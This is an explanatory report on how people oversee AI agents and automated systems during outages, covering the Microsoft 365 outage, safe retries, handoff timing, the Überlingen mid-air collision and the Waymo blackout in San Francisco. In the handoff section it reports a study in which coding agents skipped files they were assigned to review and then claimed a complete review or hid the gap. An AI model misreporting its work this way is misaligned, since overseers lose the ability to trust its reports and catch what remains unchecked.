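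On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the number of servers, North American traffic was at its daily peak, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used. Microsoft says the gateways could have handled all three conditions at once without the defect.

The Teams traffic had moved because a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which draws on the final report. At 01:07 UTC, automatic software switched Teams to the second gateway system. The fallback protected Teams but increased the load on Exchange Online, which began to fail about fifteen hours later, at 16:20 UTC.

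As gateway servers stopped responding, traffic-management software sent their users to the remaining servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. The software also moved traffic to other regions, which spread the failure around the world. Microsoft later concluded that its regional failure zones, the groups of equipment meant to contain a fault, were "too large", according to Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage*. The company also said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools had caused the outage.

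Recovery was slow because, as in the invented example, waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. The usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers wrote an update. They then took large blocks of servers offline, in some cases more than half a region, repaired them and returned them to service, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes. This outage is a less clear example of metastable failure than the one at AWS, because the defect remained until the engineers removed it.

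Microsoft Teams, which could switch away from the faulty gateways, recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. Spare capacity helps the services that can switch to it, but it has to be large enough for all of them to switch at once. The same applies to AI agents that all switch to a second model provider when the first one fails.

### What customers had to check

The impact of Microsoft's outage ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, but customers still had to find out what had happened to their own work. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, a commentary in Eurasia Review, gives several examples. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and some applications closed through the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks. In England, NHS Supply Chain reported delays to incoming orders, though its warehouses kept working and staff could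 telephone customers. In Brazil, lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents, so the National Council of Justice removed the time pressure by suspending court deadlines for both days, a power few organisations have.

At first, it was hard to tell even whether an email had arrived. Microsoft normally tries to deliver a message for 24 hours, but extended this to 48. Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais* points out that the final report first states that no email was lost, then acknowledges several pages later that some messages had expired. These were addressed to personal mailboxes unused for more than 30 days. Microsoft says it delivered all the queued business mail.

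The longer delivery period kept messages from being lost but made it harder to tell whether a missing message was lost or just late. Suppose a company emailed an order on 12 November and the supplier had not received it by the next morning. If the company sent a second order, the first could still arrive that afternoon, and the supplier would have two. Audit logs, which record who did what in a company's systems, might have settled such questions, but Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma* reports that the outage may have delayed searches of those logs too.

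### Resuming without doing things twice

When a connection drops in the middle of an action, an agent doesn't know whether the action went through. In a hypothetical case in the *Eurasia Review* commentary, a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before the cloud service fails. The supplier accepts the order, but its confirmation never reaches the agent. A staff member phones and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. The agent's saved record still reads "awaiting confirmation", so when the connection returns, the agent may order again.

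When an agent gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, may have arrived and failed, may have succeeded with the reply lost, or may still be waiting in a queue. The agent often sees the same error message in all four cases.

Some actions are safe to repeat because doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Programmers call these actions idempotent. Setting an order to 1,000 units is idempotent, but adding 100 units to it is not. Deletions can be either. An agent can safely repeat an instruction to delete file number 4821, provided the system never reuses the number. If it repeats "delete the oldest backup", it destroys a second backup. If it repeats "delete the folder called Drafts", it will delete any new folder that somebody has since created with that name.

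A unique request identifier can make a purchase safe to repeat. It works as follows:

1. Before sending the order, the software around the agent creates an identifier and saves it with the details of the order.
2. The supplier's system accepts the order and stores the identifier with the result, in a single step.
3. After the outage, the agent's software sends the same order with the same identifier.
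4. The supplier's system finds the identifier in its records and returns the first result instead of creating a second order.

The software should save the identifier before sending the order, because a crash between sending and saving could lose it. The supplier should store the order and the identifier in one step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave an order that the system would not recognise later. The surrounding software should create the identifier, because a language model may word its request differently the second time, as Wang and colleagues observed. The method can still fail if a restarted agent plans the whole job again and creates a new identifier for the same purchase.

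The supplier also has to support the method and keep the identifiers long enough. If it deletes them after 24 hours, an agent that resumes after a two-day outage can still buy everything twice. The supplier also can't use an identifier to detect an order that a worried employee placed by telephone in the meantime.

Because of these gaps, an organisation needs reconciliation, which means comparing its own list of unfinished actions with the records of whoever was supposed to carry them out. If the supplier has the order, the agent marks it complete. If the supplier has definitely not received it, someone checks that the hospital still needs the supplies and that the spending approval is still valid, and the agent sends the order with its original identifier. If the records disagree or a message may still be in a queue, the agent waits for a person to decide.

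Reconciliation takes time, and under a deadline it may be better to act without it. The commentary rejects both a blind retry and a complete halt, but the right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the hospital's order went through. A duplicate would cost $500 to return, and a missing delivery would cost $10,000. Ordering again has an expected cost of 0.7 × $500, or $350, while doing nothing has one of 0.3 × $10,000, or $3,000, so the hospital should order again if it cannot reach the supplier in time. Now suppose the same 70% chance applies to a $10,000 payment, where a duplicate would be hard to recover and the late fee is $500. Paying again has an expected cost of $7,000 and waiting has one of $150, so the agent should wait. An organisation can work out such rules for each kind of action before an outage.

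All the agents will also try to check their unfinished work as soon as the service returns, and their requests can overload it again. Letting them resume in small groups, starting with the most urgent work, avoids this.

Until then, somebody has to be able to keep the agents stopped. The *Eurasia Review* commentary warns that one identity service, the system that checks who may log in, may control the agent, the override and the backup application. In the AWS outage, virtual machines that were already running kept running while some customers could not sign in to the console. An agent on one of those machines could have kept working while its owner was unable to sign in and stop it.

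## Handing a task to a person while the clock runs

When an agent cannot finish a job, it often passes the job to a person. The person has to find out what went wrong before acting, and the deadline does not move. Such handoffs are routine. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

### Five stages and the time margin

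Suppose a payments agent has prepared a batch of transfers that the bank will send automatically in 60 seconds, and one account number is wrong. The software has to notice the mismatch, and its alert has to reach an overseer. She has to work out what is wrong, decide whether to stop the whole batch or one transfer, and then do it. Written out stage by stage, the time margin is

M = T − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)

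where T is the time from the start of the trouble to the harm, and t₁ to t₅ are the lengths of the five stages.

| Illustration, in seconds | As planned | Each stage 10% longer |
|---|---|---|
| The software notices | 10 | 11 |
| The alert reaches the overseer | 5 | 5.5 |
| She works out what is wrong | 20 | 22 |
| She decides | 10 | 11 |
| She acts | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 55 | 60.5 |
| Margin out of 60 seconds | 5 | −0.5 |

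No stage overruns by more than two seconds, but the batch goes out half a second before she can stop it. A drill timed from the alert's arrival would record a comfortable 40 seconds and leave out the 15 that had already passed.

Stage lengths also vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose the bank allows 75 seconds, which raises the average margin to 20 seconds, and each stage has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of a fifth of its average length. If the stages vary independently, a slow one is often offset by a quick one. The total then has a standard deviation of 5.4 seconds and, if it follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the handoff misses the deadline about once in 10,000 times. But an unusual fault may take longer to detect, understand and decide on. If one cause stretches every stage in proportion, the total's standard deviation is 11 seconds and the handoff misses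 the deadline about once in 29 times. Each stage varies by the same amount in both cases, so a planner who timed the stages separately could not tell which case applied.

Sometimes the agent never alerts anyone. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an obvious error message, but in 59% when it returned a wrong but believable value. In the other 41%, an overseer waiting for an alert would not have received one. An alert can also come too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" does not provide meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the agent has made the change that matters.

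### Taking over midway or starting again

Some companies already use people as a fallback for agents that make telephone calls. Shivam describes two ways of doing this in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, an article in India's Business Standard.

Google designed Duplex, which booked restaurant tables and appointments, to recognise when it could not complete a task and signal a human operator. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a person speaking, and 15% of the rest needed a person to intervene, so people took part in about 36% of calls. When Google extended Duplex to a new kind of task, experienced operators supervised it in real time until it performed well enough. An operator who has been following a call has much less to find out before taking over, but live supervision occupies an operator even on calls that go well.

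Meta has been testing a different arrangement for its assistant, Muse. When Muse cannot complete a call, it can hand the request to a trained person, who places the call instead. The caller needs to know what the user wants but doesn't have to take over a conversation that has already gone wrong. According to an internal post seen by Reuters, a Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in tests, more often than the AI alone. These results show that people are good at making such calls, but they are little evidence of how well people take over a call halfway through.

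Having a new person start the task again works well for a dinner reservation, because a failed first call does little harm. It is riskier for a half-finished bank transfer, because that person may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Starting again can also be slow. When TechCrunch tested a shopping feature from the AI company Perplexity, which also used human checkers, one toothpaste purchase took eight hours.

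### What gets lost in transfer

In an invented example, an agent is looking for a refrigerated truck to move vaccines out of a failing cold store. At 5:15 pm it passes the job to a dispatcher with the message "No truck found. Please arrange transport before 6 pm."

The dispatcher telephones the nearest haulage company, which the agent has already tried. A second company offers a truck, and she starts to book it. She does not know that the agent turned this truck down because its cooling unit cannot keep the vaccines cold enough. The 6 pm deadline in the message is written as a fact, but the agent estimated it from a single temperature reading. The message also leaves out how much she may spend and whether the agent has stopped looking, so she and the agent may each book a truck.

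A few lines would cover all the missing details: which companies the agent called, why it rejected the second truck, how sure it is of the deadline, how much she may spend, and that the agent will take no further action. Each one she has to discover for herself adds to the time she needs to work out what is wrong.

Agents also lose information when they hand work to one another. In one of the two main systems that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager agent assembled a team of specialists for each question. In 10 of the 59 failed runs, it gave the team a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the specialists never received the real question. Wang and colleagues also warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". They cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete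 review or did not disclose the gap. About 54% of all runs would therefore have misled an overseer about what remained to be checked.

Sending the overseer the agent's full record does not solve the problem when time is short. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word log takes two and a half minutes to read. Ahmed and colleagues describe research in which detailed explanations meant to help people judge an AI system's advice overloaded them and made them more likely to defer to it. The record may also contain information the new person should not see. Meta employees worried that Muse would pass sensitive information to call-centre contractors, and one wrote that the company was "one bug away" from such a leak.

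An overseer who already knows the plan needs less explanation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers did little real-time monitoring of their agents. Much of their oversight came earlier, when they set limits on an agent or planned the work with it. A developer who helped write the plan knows the reasons for it but not what the agent has done since.

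### Overseers who are out of practice

A good handoff message cannot supply skills that the recipient lacks. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that automating routine work turns the people who used to do it into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a related difficulty, the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in 1995. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as showing that people who leave more work to automation can become less able to understand the state of the system and to intervene effectively.

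The two problems need different remedies. Skill fades over months without practice, and an organisation can slow the loss by having overseers regularly do the work themselves. Even a skilled overseer's picture of the current job can be out of date within minutes. Practice doesn't help with this, because a dispatcher can't learn from it which haulage companies the agent called that afternoon.

Both problems reduce the time margin in a way that designers can easily miss. A designer may measure how fast people work when they do a job every day, then build a system in which they do it twice a year. As the automation improves, handoffs become rarer and people go longer without practice. A more reliable agent will still cause less harm overall if it needs help much less often, but the remaining handoffs may go worse than the designer's measurements suggest.

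### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants, all of whom knew at least basic Python, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the fault was silent, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

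Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An organisation that asks overseers how confident they are will therefore learn little about whether they have caught the error.

Most participants did check the code. The researchers traced how far each check got:

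| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but one with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

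People took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A six-minute limit would have ended a typical successful attempt before the person finished. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault, so the difference does not show that slower checking finds more faults. The experiment had no deadline. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, people recalled that under time pressure they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had reached its result. This suggests that a deadline would lower the success rate, but the size of the drop can't be estimated from people's recollections.

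Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with the share fixed. The difference by skill level fits Bainbridge's concern that overseers need to know the underlying work, though the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study also compared different people, so it cannot show how years of supervising an agent affect one person's skill.

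A visible failure might make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference is large, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed 40% of the silent faults that came after a visible failure and 39% of those that came before it.

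Participants improved more clearly between the two halves of the experiment. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised faults more often. The feedback may have helped, or they may have learned from doing the tasks.

The researchers planted the faults, and the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% is not a general estimate of how well people oversee agents. Unlike many overseers, the participants had read the requirements, had given the agent its instructions and could take as long as they liked. An overseer called in halfway through a job has to do the same checking with less knowledge and less time.

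### One controller at two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 60 passengers and nine crew collided with a DHL Boeing 757 freighter over southern Germany, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by the US aviation regulator (FAA). All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The most detailed record is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), which gives the events near Überlingen second by second in Coordinated Universal Time.

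Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft, which were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes. Two controllers were on duty that night. At about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, as managers had allowed for years when traffic was light. Neither knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance to land at Friedrichshafen. The remaining controller had to handle it on another radio frequency from the next workstation, so he rolled his chair between the two workstations. The centre's manual required a controller to give such an approach unrestricted attention.

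Technicians were changing the computer system that night. Their work put the radar display into a fallback mode, which switched off a visual warning of aircraft on conflicting paths. A memorandum said that controllers would have to work in this mode but did not explicitly mention that they would lose the warning. Two extra staff members were on duty to help during the work, but nobody had told the controller what their tasks were, so he did not know what help he could ask for.

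The work also shut down the main telephone system. The backup system then developed a fault, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. German controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning about the two aircraft on their own radar 128 seconds before the collision. They understood the danger and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. They could have broadcast a general warning on the emergency radio frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

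The same maintenance job had disabled two separate safeguards, the visual warning and the telephones, on a night when only one controller was watching the radar.

The controller's printed flight strips also did not mark where the two routes crossed. They gave each aircraft's route, height and expected times, and he would have had to compare the strips to find the conflict.

One handoff that night went smoothly. Twelve seconds before the Boeing's first warning of other traffic, the copilot, who was going to the lavatory, handed control to the captain. The captain confirmed a second later that he had taken over. He was sitting beside the copilot with the same instruments in front of him, so the copilot had little to explain.

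### The time margin in Zurich

The BFU's figures give a rough estimate of how much time the controller had. The aircraft had planned cruising speeds of 463 and 470 knots and met at right angles, so they were closing at about 11 nautical miles (20 kilometres) a minute. With the radar in fallback mode, controllers had to keep aircraft at the same height at least 7 nautical miles apart. These two would have come within that distance about 38 seconds before they collided.

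To separate the aircraft by height, the controller had to get one of them 1,000 feet lower before then. At 1,500 feet a minute, the descent would take 40 seconds, and his instruction took about 8 seconds to say. He therefore needed about 48 seconds, plus the time it took to notice the problem and decide what to do.

The visual warning normally appeared two minutes before aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, which would have given the controller about 117 seconds before the 7-mile limit. Subtracting the 48 seconds leaves about 69 seconds for him to notice, understand and decide, and for the crew to react. He began his instruction 43 seconds before the collision, when only 5 seconds remained before the limit. Subtracting the same 48 seconds from those 5 gives a margin of about minus 43 seconds. This supports the BFU's finding that he acted too late to maintain the required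 separation. The collision may still have been avoidable, because that separation includes a large safety allowance.

A separate audible alarm still worked, but it went off only when the aircraft were within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. It sounded 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the control room heard it.

### Two safeguards that worked against each other

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether their paths will come too close. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before closest approach. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

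The design allows for the time people need. The first warning gives pilots about 13 seconds to prepare, and training guidance expects them to respond to the instruction within 5 seconds. This leaves 30 seconds, enough for each aircraft to move up to 750 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. Over Überlingen the warnings came on time, but the controller's instruction arrived between them:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
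|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
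| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper, but the pilot pushed forward again after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, although it was approaching from their left.

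Either safeguard would probably have prevented the collision by itself. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in a simulation that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The controller's instruction might also have worked, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. But the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended.

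A second safeguard is another chance to prevent harm only if the two safeguards do not interfere with each other. The usual calculations of redundancy assume they don't. TCAS had instructed the Boeing crew to descend on the basis that the Tupolev would climb. The controller had told the Tupolev crew to descend without knowing that the Boeing was descending. An automatic link could have sent TCAS instructions to controllers' screens, but nobody had activated it. The controller therefore depended on a radio report, which came 23 seconds after the Boeing crew received its TCAS instruction.

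### Which instruction takes priority

The crew had to settle this conflict in seconds, and the written rules gave them mixed guidance. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. Another let them use their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operations manual described looking out of the window and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid.

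A clearer rule had existed since 1998, when Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities advised pilots in a training leaflet to follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's. The BFU found that the regulations as a whole were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous rules differently. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

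There are good reasons to give TCAS priority at the last moment. It recalculated the time to the closest approach every second, while the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. It also coordinated the movements of both aircraft, which the controller could do only by giving two instructions. But the rule protects people fully only if both crews follow it. Engineers had already developed a change to TCAS that would help when one crew did not. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, the changed system would have reversed its instructions during the encounter, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had followed the reversed instruction.

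The same conflict can arise in AI deployments. Suppose a monitoring program detects that a payments agent has frozen and starts a backup agent to finish the job. An overseer notices that payments have stopped and restarts the first agent. Either response alone would have worked, but together they pay the remaining suppliers twice. The company could decide in advance that the monitoring program has priority, but it would also have to show the overseer that the backup has started. ICAO's procedures already told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the controller in Zurich never heard the report.

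## When many systems call on the same few people: the Waymo blackout

The Zurich controller had two workstations to watch, but a company that runs a fleet of AI systems may have one person on call for dozens of them. This works as long as the systems need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, to send requests for help on the same evening. Some of them stood in the road while they waited for an answer.

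### Why companies share a team

Suppose one overseer approves requests from a group of agents. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before the overseer starts on one:

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time the overseer is busy. If a request takes two minutes, the average wait is 2 minutes when the overseer is busy half the time, 8 minutes at 80%, 18 at 90% and 38 at 95%. A manager who cuts the overseer's idle time from 20% to 5% makes the agents wait almost five times as long.

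A good reason to have one team serve many systems is that it shortens the wait for an answer. If ten overseers are each busy 90% of the time and keep separate queues, the average wait is 18 minutes. If they all take requests from one queue, it falls to about 1.3 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. But sharing a team also makes the systems dependent on one another, since a surge of requests from some of them delays the answers to all the others.

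Suppose a company with several thousand driverless cars employs 70 operators. Each takes 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 60 requests arrive each minute and keep 30 operators busy on average. If the cars send requests independently of one another, the chance that all 70 operators are busy at a given moment is less than one in a billion, so the team looks more than twice as large as it needs to be.

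Then a power cut raises the rate to 200 requests a minute for ten minutes. The operators can't keep up, and the queue grows by 60 requests a minute. At the end of the ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last car in the queue waits more than four minutes. After the rate drops back to 60, the team needs seven and a half minutes to clear the queue. To keep every wait under 30 seconds, the company would need 96 operators, 66 of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

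### When waiting cars cause more requests

A car waiting in the road can block other cars from the same fleet, which then ask for help too. Suppose each waiting car causes one extra request every five minutes. If the surge lasts four minutes, about 370 cars are waiting when it ends. They add about 74 requests a minute, bringing the total to 134. The operators can answer 140 a minute, so the queue slowly shrinks. If the surge lasts five minutes, about 515 cars are waiting when it ends. The total is then 163 requests a minute, and the queue keeps growing even though the surge is over.

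This resembles the retry overloads described earlier, but those consisted largely of duplicate requests that a service could safely discard. Here every request comes from a stuck car. Operators can still save time by choosing which request to answer first. If one car is blocking ten others, answering its request may free all eleven, since the cars behind it can't move until it does.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

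The power cut followed a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune.

Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely go. The car then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

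The times below come mainly from that filing. The first complaint comes from Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The messages to and from the mayor and the press come from Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| About 2:30 pm | A caller reports a stalled Waymo to the city's complaint line |
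| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it is still carrying passengers |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
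| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the places he reported are clear |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But the complaint line received its first call by mid-afternoon, and Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, said the problems began almost immediately. Both accounts may be right if a few cars stalled early and the backlog of requests formed only at about five o'clock.

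As answers slowed, some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At least three hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

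Emergency staff could also reach Waymo through a telephone hotline for first responders. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, according to Carroll's statement at the hearing, they called it 31 times and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called for the hearing, compared this with the 30 seconds that he said the law requires. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge that left cars standing therefore also delayed the people who most urgently needed them moved. The mayor got through by contacting the chief executive directly, which few emergency workers could do.

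### What the figures count

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo first treated its number of stoppage events as confidential, then disclosed it on 30 January 2026. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the area without power and had 1,593 stoppage events, or nearly two per car on average.

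More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo's staff or others retrieved the remaining cars by hand. The transportation authority's count of at least 63 retrievals fits this, since 63 is just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. But the authority confused stops with cars when it wrote in its summary that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

Waymo adds that many stops may have had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for a remote assistant. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days after the power cut, gives a more favourable figure of more than 7,000 dark signals crossed and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. This suggests that the cars could usually handle such a junction, but the post does not report how long they waited first. A car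 that waited ten minutes and then crossed could appear in both totals.

The number of remote assistants is less certain. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 are on duty at any time for the whole fleet, while The Voice of San Francisco describes a staff of about 70, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If 70 assistants were on duty, each covered about 36 cars. Waymo declined to give the supervisors the ratio, so outsiders cannot check how close the team was to its limit on a normal day.

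CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing instead describes slow answers. The difference matters because extra staff would help with slow answers but not with cars they could not reach.

### Competing explanations

Waymo's explanation is that its cars sent more confirmation requests than its staff could answer. It had introduced the check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and it says the check worked well in smaller power cuts. In this blackout, its fleet was larger and a third of the city lost power.

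Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many of them at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered three guesses about the cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had explained what happened. The cars might have lost contact, they might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when there were too many. Waymo's later account fits the third guess best. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam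 may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and the illustration with 70 operators shows roughly what each could do. If the cars had sent half as many requests during the surge, or 100 a minute, no lasting queue would have formed. If the company had stopped the surge after three minutes, 180 requests would have been waiting instead of 600, and the last car would have waited 77 seconds. But suspending the service is not enough to stop a surge, because cars already on the road still have to pass dark signals to reach a depot or a safe place to park. Waymo told the supervisors that it had not paused the service at once because letting passengers finish their trips was safer for them.

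Waymo's explanation and Koopman's are compatible. The check explains the number of requests, but a company that multiplies its fleet should expect an old rule to produce more of them. Finding this out before a blackout is part of managing operations. Smith's point applies beyond blackouts, because cars can also block one another after a flood or a concert.

Waymo describes its cars as fully autonomous, but Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for an answer, where a human driver would not stop, may belong at level 3 of the usual classification of automated driving. At level 3 the system may rely on a person to take over, while at level 4 it must be able to reach a safe state by itself. If the car pulled over before asking, a fire engine could get past while it waited.

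Others drew opposite conclusions about human involvement. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He blamed a rule that requires a mobile connection, which is a weak argument if the cars never lost contact. But a human check does cause a problem when it leaves a car standing in a junction, and a company has to weigh this against the mistakes the check prevents. That comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's assistants told a car not to go, which Waymo has not published.

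### What changed afterwards

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there know the signals have failed and "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a Waymo manager said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not say when it would have enough staff to answer faster.

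These measures partly address all three explanations. Marking a region reduces the number of questions, the alert lets managers act sooner, and sorting requests by urgency is a first step towards treating the cars as a group. But a person or program still has to recognise a blackout and mark it correctly, and a wrong mark would affect every car in the region at once. If the mark covered a few streets where the lights still worked, for example, the cars there would have to rely on their own cameras instead of the company's mark.

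The state's response went through several agencies. In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. On 14 August the commission's staff approved the company's expansion into more of California. San Diego's public transport agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, citing the December power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set this protest aside as outside the scope of the staff's review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The staff explained that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for whether the cars drive safely on public roads, and that broader policy belongs in a separate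 proceeding. The city has no power to regulate the cars.

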